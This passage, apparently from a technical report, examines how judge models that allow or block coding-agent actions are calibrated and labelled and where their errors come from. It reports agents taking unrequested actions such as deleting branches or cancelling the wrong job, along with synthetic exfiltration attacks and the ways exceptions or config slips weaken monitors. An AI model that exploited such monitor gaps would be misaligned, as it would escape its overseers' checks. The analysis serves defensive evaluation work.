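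Ten equal bins are also too wide for the thresholds that the cost rule recommends. Cut-offs of 0.1%, 1% and 2.9% all fall in the first bin, which covers 0 to 10%, and errors within that bin can cancel out. If half its actions score 0.01 and half score 0.05, but 5% of the first group and 1% of the second are dangerous, the average score and the observed share are both 3%, so the bin shows no error. A team that wants to use the cost rule should look at actions scored near its intended threshold and count how many were dangerous. That takes a lot of labelling, since 1,000 actions with a true probability of 1% contain only about ten dangerous ones.

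Overconfidence is easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw log-odds by a constant, which pulls its probabilities towards 50% if the constant is greater than one. With one constant for each model, Hu cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. None of the decisions changed, because temperature scaling doesn't reorder the items or move any of them across 50%. It can give the cost rule better probabilities, but it can't help a judge tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

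Both studies dealt with text rather than agent actions, and auto mode's yes-or-no judge offers no scores to check.

### Capping the false-positive rate

A team that doesn't trust its judge's probabilities, or can't agree on how bad a miss is, can set a maximum FPR and choose the lowest cut-off that stays within it. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the FPR, so this gives the best recall the limit allows. The scores don't need to be probabilities, because only their order matters. Since the FPR depends only on harmless actions, the team can choose the cut-off without dangerous examples, which are much harder to collect. It does need them to measure recall.

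The simple version of this method is to try cut-offs on labelled examples and keep one that seems to meet the cap. Bista and colleagues, in *ConformalGuard*, used a more careful version called conformal prediction. They kept the judge fixed and had it score 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. When a new email arrived, they counted how many of these calibration emails had scored at least as high, and calculated a p-value:

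*p* = (1 + number of calibration emails scoring at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is 2,000. For a cap of 1%, the system flags an email if *p* is 0.01 or less. If 30 calibration emails scored at least as high as the new one, *p* is 31 / 2,001, or about 1.5%, and the email passes. If 19 did, *p* is 20 / 2,001, just under 1%, and the system flags it.

The p-value measures how unusual the email's score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is phishing. If a new legitimate email comes from the same source as the 2,000 calibration emails, it is equally likely to take any place when all 2,001 are ranked by score. The chance that it lands in the top 20 is at most 1%, however the judge's scores are distributed. Ties can only lower this chance, because the formula ranks the new email below any calibration email with the same score.

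The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the FPR from a particular set can exceed the cap. With BERT as the judge and a cap of 1%, calibration sets of 100 emails produced an average FPR of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2%, and Bista and colleagues recommend at least that many. A lower cap requires a larger set because the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1). A team that wanted the FPR of 0.05% worked out earlier would need at least 1,999 harmless actions. With fewer, the system would never block anything, and with exactly 1,999 it would block only actions that scored higher than all of them.

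For Claude Sonnet 4, Bista and colleagues compared four ways to set the threshold, with a target FPR of 1%. Choosing a cut-off directly on a validation set, a separate set of labelled emails, gave an FPR of 4.0% and a recall of 93.8% on the test emails. Temperature scaling gave the same result, as did isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of bad emails observed around it. With 11 scores, both methods only relabel the same 11 groups of emails, and the cut-off stays between the same two groups. Conformal prediction moved the cut-off, which lowered the FPR to 0.8% but also lowered recall to 87.5%.

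The change removed about 125 false positives and added about 255 misses, which looks like a poor trade because about half of the test emails were bad. If one email in 1,000 were bad, the same change would remove about 3,200 false positives per 100,000 emails and add about six misses.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from conformal prediction. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to tell an FPR of 4% from one of 1%, so the overshoot is probably not due to chance. It may come from ties. A method that finds the score marking the top 1% of legitimate emails and flags everything at or above it will also flag every other email with that score, and with 11 scores that can be a large group. Counting the false positives at each of the 11 possible cut-offs might have avoided most of the problem. Bista and colleagues point out that a plain threshold chosen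 with the test labels would match the conformal one exactly. With BERT's 1,176 scores, the two methods were already close, at 0.8% and 0.6%.

Conformal prediction can't make coarse scores any finer. For Claude Sonnet 4, different caps gave these results:

| Cap on FPR | Measured FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
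| 10% | 6.0% | 97.0% |

Raising the cap from 1% to 5% made no difference, but lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% left the judge almost useless. GPT-4o did worse at a cap of 1%. None of its ten scores gave a cut-off near the cap, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use.

One way round this is to break ties at random, so that the system flags some of the emails with a given score and passes others. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of its decisions then depended on chance. If a judge of agent actions did the same, an agent that retried a blocked command unchanged might get a different answer, so limits on retries would matter even more.

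Trying many thresholds introduces another source of error, because one may meet the cap on the calibration set by luck. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked thresholds from a grid to decide when a group of AI agents could skip a step such as checking an answer. They calculated a separate error bound for each threshold and warn that such bounds don't account for the search across thresholds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a remedy that works for any cap of this kind. Applied to a judge, the method starts with the highest threshold, which blocks almost nothing, and tests whether the FPR is convincingly below the cap. It then lowers the threshold one step at a time, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It can pick a threshold that breaks the cap only if the first threshold whose true FPR exceeds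 the cap passes by mistake. Because that is a single test, adding thresholds to the list doesn't increase the risk.

Such tests can require a lot of data if the statistical bound is loose. With the standard bound in that paper, certifying an error rate below 1% with 90% confidence takes about 15,000 examples, even if none of them is an error. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only about 230.

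*ConformalGuard* tested email filtering with models that are now well out of date, and there appears to be no direct replication on agent actions. Agent actions are a harder case for the method because actions from the same session resemble each other. A calibration set of 2,000 actions from 40 sessions therefore carries much less information than 2,000 unrelated emails. The guarantee also no longer holds when the harmless actions the judge sees in deployment stop resembling those in the calibration set.

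The closest work on agents is *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies a related method to the arguments of an agent's tool calls, such as the account and amount in a call that pays an invoice. If a team caps the average error across a call's ten arguments at 5%, the judge could be wrong about the account half the time and still meet the cap. The paper therefore assigns each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and sets a separate threshold and error limit for each role. This addresses attacks in which a hostile web page or email changes one important argument. The paper doesn't show whether a cap would hold for a general judge that allows or blocks whole actions.

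### Adding a third verdict

Some systems also let the judge refer doubtful cases to a person. If the judge gives a numeric score, this takes two cut-offs. The system allows actions that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and asks a person about the rest. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example in a statistics library's documentation, chooses two cut-offs for a judge that looks for made-up answers. It requires at least 80% of the judge's "made up" verdicts and 85% of its "not made up" verdicts to be correct. Picking what looked best on the calibration data gave a single cut-off of 0.40 and no abstentions. The statistical method chose 0.40 and 0.50 and left 8% of cases undecided. On new data, 87% of "made up" verdicts were correct with the two cut-offs, compared with 81% with the single one.

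The judge's scores in this example are simulated, and half of the answers are fabricated. If only one in 1,000 answers were fabricated, the same cut-offs would give a precision of about 0.7% instead of 87%. When dangerous actions are rare, it is therefore more useful to cap the false positive rate than to set a minimum precision.

Costs can also determine when to ask. Let *A* be the cost of interrupting a person, and assume for now that the person always answers correctly. Asking is cheaper than allowing when *A* is less than *pM*, and cheaper than blocking when *A* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*. The judge should therefore ask when

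*A* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *A* / *F*.

If a miss loses 1,000 minutes, a false positive 30 and a question two, the judge should ask whenever the probability of danger is between 0.2% and 93%. If the agent can recover from a false positive in one minute, the judge should never ask, because blocking a harmless action loses less time than asking. This is one argument for auto mode's design, in which a person normally hears about blocks only when they accumulate.

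The range in which asking is best shrinks sharply if people often approve dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a user caught the same share, and the losses were again 1,000, 30 and two minutes, asking would be best only when the probability that the action is dangerous was between about 1.5% and 3.1%. The judge should allow the action below that range and block it above.

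*ConformalGuard* passes an email with a p-value above 0.10, sends one between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst, and sends anything lower to a specialist or blocks it automatically. Up to 10% of legitimate emails may therefore be sent to a person or blocked. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions in a session could be interrupted up to 20 times, so a coding tool would need a much narrower middle range.

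*Safety Sentry* builds the third verdict into the judge itself. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to label each proposed action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". They used 7,767 labelled steps, about half of them from agents working on real office software such as a ticketing system and a password manager. "Ask" covers actions that could be fine but whose target, authority or effect is unclear, such as a payment with no amount. "Refuse" covers actions that no user should be able to approve, such as destroying audit records.

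The model gives a probability to each of the three labels. If "refuse" has the highest, the system refuses and no setting can change that. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)),

and runs the action if *q* is at least the threshold *τ*. If not, it asks the user. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse". Then *q* is 0.67, so the action runs at a threshold of 0.65 but leads to a question at 0.68. A team can make the same model more or less cautious by changing *τ*, without retraining it.

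Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.68 by trying values on the test set, which tends to make error rates look too low. At that threshold, the system asked unnecessarily about 5.1% of the actions labelled "execute" and ran 5.0% of those labelled "ask". When they repeated the selection on separate data, they got 0.65, with error rates of 4.6% and 5.1%, so choosing the threshold on the test set made little difference here. On an email service the model had never seen, unnecessary questions rose to 16.5% at the 0.68 threshold.

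Most of the general models that Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made many more errors of both kinds. DeepSeek-V3 asked unnecessarily only 3.7% of the time but ran 58% of the actions that called for a question. The researchers could shift this balance in their own model, but each general model had one fixed operating point because the commercial interfaces don't reveal the probabilities of the first token.

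The best threshold also varied by service, from 0.78 for the password manager to 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. Chen and colleagues connect this to risk, since the riskiest service had the most cautious threshold. But they defined "best" as the lowest sum of the two error rates, which doesn't account for how much damage an error does. The order may instead reflect how the model's scores are distributed on each service, and with only three services it could be a coincidence.

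The threshold that minimises that sum also minimises total harm only if the two kinds of error would do equal harm in total when their rates are equal. In the test set, actions labelled "execute" and "ask" were about equally common, so minimising the sum gives one wrongly executed action about the same weight as one unnecessary question. If only one action in 100 called for a question, a wrongly executed action would get 99 times the weight. A team that used the same threshold in ordinary operation would be accepting that ratio, whether or not it matched the actual harm. Chen and colleagues say that operators have to set the threshold by hand, using experience and some trial and error.

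## Who decides which blocks and approvals were wrong?

A team needs labels showing which actions the judge should have blocked before it can tune a threshold, whether by hand or by formula. An agent's log doesn't contain these labels, so teams get them from several other sources, each with its own bias.

### Where labels come from

Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the easiest way to label it is to assume that all of it is harmless and count every block as a false positive. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knew that the 10,000 employee actions behind its FPR of 0.4% were harmless. If it assumed so, the true FPR is a little lower, because some of the 40 or so blocks were correct. For example, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the judge's recall were 83%, about eight blocks would be correct and the true FPR would be 0.32%. The assumption is much worse for counting misses,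 because every dangerous action that the judge allowed then counts as a correct decision.

User approvals are also plentiful, but people approve nearly everything. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, labels based on approvals would have counted 800 correct blocks as false positives. And users can approve actions they have no authority to approve, such as deleting a colleague's branch.

Anthropic's 52 overeager actions come from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. These labels are more trustworthy because a person objected to a specific action, but the set includes only what people noticed, and they are more likely to notice a deleted database than a file copied to the wrong place. If the actions people notice are also easier for a judge to catch, the true FNR is higher than 17%. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something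 dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

Synthetic actions are dangerous by design, and a team can generate as many as it likes. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out included web requests carrying sensitive data, git pushes to untrusted servers and credentials hidden in web addresses. The judge missed 5.7% of them, a third of its miss rate on the real overeager actions, possibly because invented attacks contain less of a genuine user request that the judge could mistake for consent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. After improvements, the judge missed 7% of these. Anthropic warns against treating that as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

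A team can also have another model, a grader, label the actions afterwards. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus with human verification for their benchmark of auto mode. A grader can label thousands of actions cheaply, but without human checks its mistakes stay in the labels.

The deletion that followed the request to "clean up old branches" could get a different label depending on the source. If the user had clicked "allow", it would count as harmless. If nobody had missed the branches, it would have gone unnoticed in ordinary traffic. It counts as dangerous because someone noticed it and recorded it in the incident log. A grader could label it harmless or dangerous, depending on how it interpreted the request.

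### Why false positives are easier to find than misses

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the trial or committed another crime if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

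A blocked agent action never runs, so nobody sees its effect, just as nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the user can say whether they wanted the action, and they have a reason to complain if they did. An allowed action has visible effects, but people seldom check them. In the OpenAI snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, one person could review the seven denials in a few minutes, but finding any misses would mean checking the 713 approvals.

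Companies also tend to publish what is easy to count. Cursor, whose coding tool also has a judge, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode led to at least one interruption. This helps measure how much the mode disrupts users, but not how many dangerous actions got through.

This imbalance can make a judge more lenient with each revision. Take the judge from earlier, which reviews 100,000 actions, wrongly blocks 400 harmless ones and misses 17 of 100 dangerous ones. Suppose users report half of the false positives and a tenth of the misses, and the team writes an exception that removes 100 false positives but lets five more dangerous actions through. If each false positive wastes 30 minutes and each miss wastes 1,000, the exception saves 3,000 minutes and loses 5,000, so it is a mistake. But the team sees only the reports, which contain 50 fewer false positives and, on average,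 half a miss more, so the exception appears to save 1,500 minutes and lose only 500.

After three such exceptions, the FPR has fallen from 0.4% to 0.1% and recall from 83% to 68%. Reported misses have risen from about two to about three, which would look like chance.

No one appears to have published a measurement of this drift, so for now it is only an argument. A single deleted production database may also be enough to push a team in the other direction, toward tighter rules. Teams can also look for misses deliberately. Anthropic's work with Apollo started from attacks that had got past the judge, and the resulting changes cut the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

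A team can look for misses by reviewing a random sample of allowed actions, but this is slow when misses are rare. The judge in the example allows about 99,500 actions, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no misses about 84% of the time. In auto mode, the team would find misses faster by reviewing the actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. At Anthropic's error rates, there would be about 8,100 of these, including about ten of the 17 misses. That is one miss in every 780 actions, compared with one in every 5,900 among all allowed actions. The remaining misses would be among actions that the first stage passed, so the team would still need some random checks.

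*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for working out error rates from partly labelled data. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case gets a label must not depend on the right answer. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. User complaints break the first condition, because people complain when they think the block was wrong. A random audit meets both conditions, and it can sample suspicious actions more often as long as the team knows the sampling rates and weights the results to match.

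An audit of allowed actions doesn't show what the blocked ones would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a strict court may jail a defendant whom a more lenient one would release. A company could likewise randomly assign sessions to a stricter or a more lenient judge and see what happens when the lenient one allows the kinds of action the strict one blocks. This would be reckless for commands that might delete a database, but the company could run those in a container that it can roll back, as Wu and colleagues did.

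### When people disagree about consent

A person who reviews every action still has to decide what the user agreed to. Auto mode's judge has the same difficulty, which explains most of the misses Anthropic examined. In one, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

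These count as misses because Anthropic treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A labeller with a looser rule would call some of them correct approvals. If the users had been happy with the action in three of the roughly nine misses, the FNR would fall from 17% to 12% (six of 49) without any change to the judge.

Asking the user afterwards doesn't always show whether the judge should have allowed an action. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name. If the guess was right, the user would probably say the deletion was fine. But the information available to the judge couldn't confirm the guess, and a judge that allowed such guesses would eventually let an agent cancel someone else's job. Anthropic says the judge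 should block the deletion. A label can record either how an action turned out or whether allowing it was reasonable given the information available. If a calibration set mixes the two, nearly identical actions can get opposite labels.

Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently look for defects in 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. They agreed on 72 of the 80 (90%), but because most conversations had no defect, two people flagging at random at those rates would have agreed on about 74%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

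Discussion can fix an oversight, but it may not settle what a vague request meant. A team can mark such cases as disputed and calculate its error rates twice, once counting the disputed cases as dangerous and once as harmless.

### A benchmark that changes only the permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that tests whether guard models follow authorisation. Each of its 50 written scenarios places one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. The request, policy and operation stay the same, and only the evidence of permission changes. In one scenario, an employee called Leah may issue refunds of up to $100, so an agent may pay out a $75 refund while that authority is active. In a forbidden context, the same kind of authority might have been withdrawn. A guard that always allows or always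 blocks gets half of the contexts right.

Three people with security experience labelled all 200 contexts, and all agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they changed three of the majority labels. The initial agreement was unusually high, which may be partly because they saw all four contexts of a scenario together, making the relevant difference easy to spot. Every scenario also comes with a written policy, whereas a labeller who has to interpret "Clean up the PR" usually has no policy to consult.

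Jing and colleagues tested eight set-ups on 160 of these contexts. Two set-ups, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

A second part of the benchmark uses public examples from two access-control systems, OpenFGA and Cedar, whose own software determines the right answer. It includes 24 test pairs in which the same request under the same policy is lawful in one situation and forbidden in the other. Three models did as follows:

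| | Single requests right (of 1,215) | Pairs fully right (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 4 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 23 |

Based on its score on single requests, Qwen3.5-9B would have judged about 12 pairs correctly if its errors were independent. It got only four right, probably because it often gave both requests in a pair the same answer. In the full test, it approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. There are few pairs and some share a policy, so the exact counts matter less than the size of the gap.

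The required answer format also made a large difference. When asked only for a decision, Qwen3.5-9B got all four contexts right in 22 of 40 written scenarios. With the short yes-or-no check from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the count fell to 11. When the model had to set out its evidence in a structured format, the count was zero, because software couldn't read most of its answers. It rose to 34 when the software forced the model to produce valid output. Without that constraint, the structured version let through none of the 80 forbidden requests because unreadable answers stopped the action, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. Labels that record only whether an action ran would show an FNR of zero for that version.

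A label based on the operation alone, such as "refunds are harmless", is wrong for half of the contexts in every scenario. A test set that includes each operation only once doesn't reveal this problem. If all its refunds happened to be authorised, a judge that ignored authorisation would get them all right.

### What happens when a model does the labelling

As a side check, Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B label the 200 written contexts. Of its 196 usable labels, 17 disagreed with the human experts, and 16 of those marked a lawful action as one to block. If a team used the model's labels to test a perfect judge, the judge would appear to have an FNR of 14%, because it would allow 16 of the 115 contexts the model marked "block".

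Other graders tend to be too lenient. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one grader the transcript of an agent's session and another read-only access to the files or website the agent had changed. On two test environments, the transcript reader caught 53% of confirmed harms, while the two graders together caught 94%. But on 86 harmless sessions from another benchmark, the grader with read-only access raised 14 false alarms, compared with 6 for the transcript reader.

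In 27 of its 31 misses, the transcript reader's stated reasons mentioned authorisation, following instructions or routine work. Anthropic found a similar mistake in its judge. The count is only suggestive, because it comes from matching words in the explanations, and nobody had checked by hand whether those reasons decided the verdict. Some of the wording, such as references to an authorised environment, was just as common when the grader caught the harm.

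### Correcting for a grader's errors

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. The method, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. It uses the grader's sensitivity, *s*, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, *c*, which is one minus the FPR. If a fraction *π* of the actions is dangerous, the grader flags a fraction

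*p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 3% of a judge's approvals as wrong. The true rate of wrong approvals is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 100,000 approvals, the grader flags 3,000, of which about 1,020 were actually wrong and 1,980 were correct.

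The estimated true rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 2.2% if the specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, and zero if it were 0.97. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates. If people had labelled 200 harmless and 200 dangerous actions to measure those rates, the 95% interval for the example would run from zero to about 3%, however many actions the grader went on to check. With 5,000 harmless actions and the same 200 dangerous ones, it would shrink to roughly 0.7–1.6%. Labelling more harmless actions helps most here because almost all of the uncertainty is in the false-alarm rate.

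Researchers already use the correction with much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, which GPT-5.4 had judged similar or not. The study estimated the model's specificity at 0.968 from 94 pairs, three of which the model got wrong, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.91 to 0.99. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but a team looking for rare misses would learn very little from such a wide range.

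When misses are as rare as in the earlier example, even a good grader can't show how many there are. If 17 of 99,500 allowed actions were misses, the grader described above would flag 2.015% of the actions, compared with 2% if there were no misses. The grader is more useful for choosing which actions people should check. Its 2,000 or so flags would include about 15 of the 17 misses, or about one miss for every 130 flagged actions.

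The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing, because with *p* at zero the formula gives zero or a negative number. Zhang and colleagues studied an automatic quality check on their ordering agent, which passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. Correcting for misjudgements by the model behind the check would not have helped, because the check failed a conversation only for technical faults such as a missing reply. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 passed.

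Prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, makes fuller use of the human labels. It starts from the share of dangerous actions in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts that share according to how much more or less often the grader flags actions in the full set than in the sample. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that it was more precise than Rogan–Gladen in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially when the grader was poor. Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the actions under study. Rogan–Gladen tolerates such differences as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same.

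None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. If the people who checked the grader read "Clean up the PR" too generously, the corrected rate will still be too low.

### What the re-graded sessions can show

These problems all affect Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The grader scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Both percentages include only harm with a severity score of at least 7, but Anthropic says it found the gap at every severity level it tested.

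The percentages are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. They therefore depend on how readily the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged all 63 in both modes, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode. On the other hand, auto mode lets an agent work for longer without stopping, which gives each session more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode more strongly.

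Grader errors don't necessarily weaken Anthropic's case either. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 in both modes, the corrected rates would be 4.9% for manual sessions and 0.5% for auto mode sessions, a larger ratio than between the uncorrected rates. But if its specificity were 0.95 for manual sessions and 0.99 for auto mode sessions, the corrected rates would be 1.5% and 1.6%, and the difference would almost disappear.

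The grader's errors could well differ between manual and auto mode. In a manual session, the user has approved many of the actions by clicking on a prompt, and the grader has to decide whether that counts as asking for them. In an auto mode session, the harmful actions that ran without a permission prompt are mostly ones that the judge wrongly allowed, often because it wrongly inferred consent. A grader that made the same mistake would count those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't name the grader or give its error rates.

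Fiedler studied such a case, in which two models answered biology questions from a standard exam benchmark. Both graders that Fiedler tried were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying a single correction to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each group fixes this. For Anthropic's study, people would have to label a sample of manual sessions and a sample of auto mode sessions, preferably without knowing which was which.

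## Can fixing false positives in one area change decisions in another?

Fixing false positives in one area can change decisions in another because the same model usually judges both, often with the same prompt and threshold. If a team's labels show that most wrongful blocks are git commands, changing how the judge treats git can also change its decisions about emails and database commands.

### One threshold for every category

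Fixing false positives in one area changes decisions in another most directly when both share a numeric threshold. Suppose a judge scores actions from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score 60 or more. To stop it from blocking harmless git commands, the team raises the threshold to 75.

| Invented figures | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked at 60 | Wrongly blocked at 75 | Dangerous actions | Missed at 60 | Missed at 75 |
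|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commands | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Outgoing email | 2,000 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Database commands | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 13,000 | 215 | 50 | 60 | 6 | 17 |

For git, the change removes 160 wrongful blocks and adds one miss. The other two categories had few wrongful blocks to remove. Many of their dangerous actions scored between 60 and 75, so their misses rise from four to 14. A team that watched only the overall FPR would see it fall from 1.7% to 0.4% and consider the fix a success. Raising the threshold for git alone would have left 55 wrongful blocks instead of 50, but seven misses instead of 17.

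A real model's error rates can differ just as much between domains. *Jev-Guard* tests a small guard model that labels material "safe" or "unsafe" in four domains. The model always chooses the more probable label, so all four domains share one cut-off. In content moderation, it wrongly flagged 54% of safe items and missed 1.8% of unsafe ones. In cybersecurity, it wrongly flagged 3% and missed 21%. Raising the cut-off to reduce false positives in content moderation would therefore add to the misses in cybersecurity. The test items come from many datasets with different labelling rules, which may explain part of the gap.

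The same model also has a separate permission gate, which lets an action run only if it gives "allow" a probability of at least 0.55. In a simulated banking task, the agent asked to look up an account balance. The gate gave "allow" a probability of 0.475, higher than "ask" or "block", but the lookup didn't run. A threshold of 0.47 would have let it through, but would also have applied to money transfers.

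### Exceptions and lists written in prose

A team that adjusts its judge through written instructions can fix a wrongful block by adding an exception. In Claude Code, exceptions go in a list called `allow`. Each exception is a sentence the judge has to interpret, so the judge may allow more than the author intended. Anthropic's judge already tends to read a user's consent too broadly, and it could do the same with an exception.

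An exception in Claude Code can also override rules other than the one that prompted it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it overrides any matching rule in `soft_deny`, the list of blocks that a user can lift. Suppose a team writes "running the staging deploy script is fine" because the judge keeps mistaking the script for a production deployment. If the agent later runs the script with a command that also downloads code and immediately executes it, the exception might override the separate rule against running downloaded code that way.

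The exceptions that come with auto mode show how much wording it takes to keep a fix in one area from changing decisions in another. By default, the agent may push to any branch of the repository it is working in, except branches whose names mark them as deployment targets, such as `production` or `gh-pages`. The judge still checks what the push contains, so it should block a force-push or a push that includes a password.

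A fix in one developer's settings can also affect an organisation's policy. Claude Code combines the organisation's lists with the developer's own. The developer can't delete the organisation's `soft_deny` rules but can add an exception that overrides one, so Anthropic warns that the combined lists are not a firm boundary.

Describing infrastructure more precisely can remove protection by accident. By default, auto mode's judge treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. If it keeps blocking connections to a harmless test machine called `prod-copy`, a team might list two real production hosts by name. The list replaces the name-based rule and ends the false positives, but if the team has forgotten a third production host, that host loses its protection.

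Even a small formatting slip can have this effect. In Claude Code, a custom list replaces the built-in rules unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. A team that meant to add one rule to `soft_deny` could therefore remove the built-in rules against force-pushes, production deployments and running downloaded scripts. Until 31 October 2026, when Anthropic removed this side effect, a custom `allow` list without the entry also removed a built-in rule about the prompts of scheduled tasks. This is a documented case of a change in one area affecting another in a released product, but the release note doesn't give the number of decisions affected.

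A fix in a project's CLAUDE.md file affects the agent as well as the judge, because both read that file. An instruction like "never force push" changes which actions the agent proposes and which ones the judge allows. If the judge then blocks fewer git commands, the team can't tell from live traffic whether the agent or the judge has changed.

*Jev-Guard* provides the clearest controlled evidence on wording. It kept the model fixed and edited the list of categories the model could choose from when describing an action. The model labelled 23 of 24 actions correctly with the original list and all 24 after a category was added. It labelled only 18 correctly when the list was reversed, although every category still meant the same thing, and 16 when categories were merged. So a team that reorders its rules while adding a new one may change decisions that have nothing to do with the new rule.

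The researchers also edited the tree of policies that the model uses to decide which rules apply to a case. Moving one branch to the top, or reversing the order of neighbouring branches, left accuracy at 190 of 200 cases. Inserting an extra level of grouping cut the number of correctly routed cybersecurity cases from 40 to 22 of 50, while the other three domains stayed at 50 of 50.

These were errors in choosing a policy or naming an action. They weren't wrong decisions to allow or block, because the permission gate doesn't read the rules the researchers edited. The model also has only two billion parameters, and a larger judge might handle such edits better.

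### Retraining and extra context

Retraining a judge on its corrected mistakes changes weights that it uses for every decision. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) report a small test with Llama Guard 3. They simulated a wave of disinformation that the model often failed to flag, then trained the model further on 480 labelled items, five times with different random seeds. Recall rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, but in four of the five runs the model blocked more harmless items than their limit allowed.

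That training was meant to catch more harmful items. Training a judge on its wrongful blocks could have the opposite side effect, making it miss more harmful actions. The experiment didn't test this, and it used chat messages rather than agent actions.

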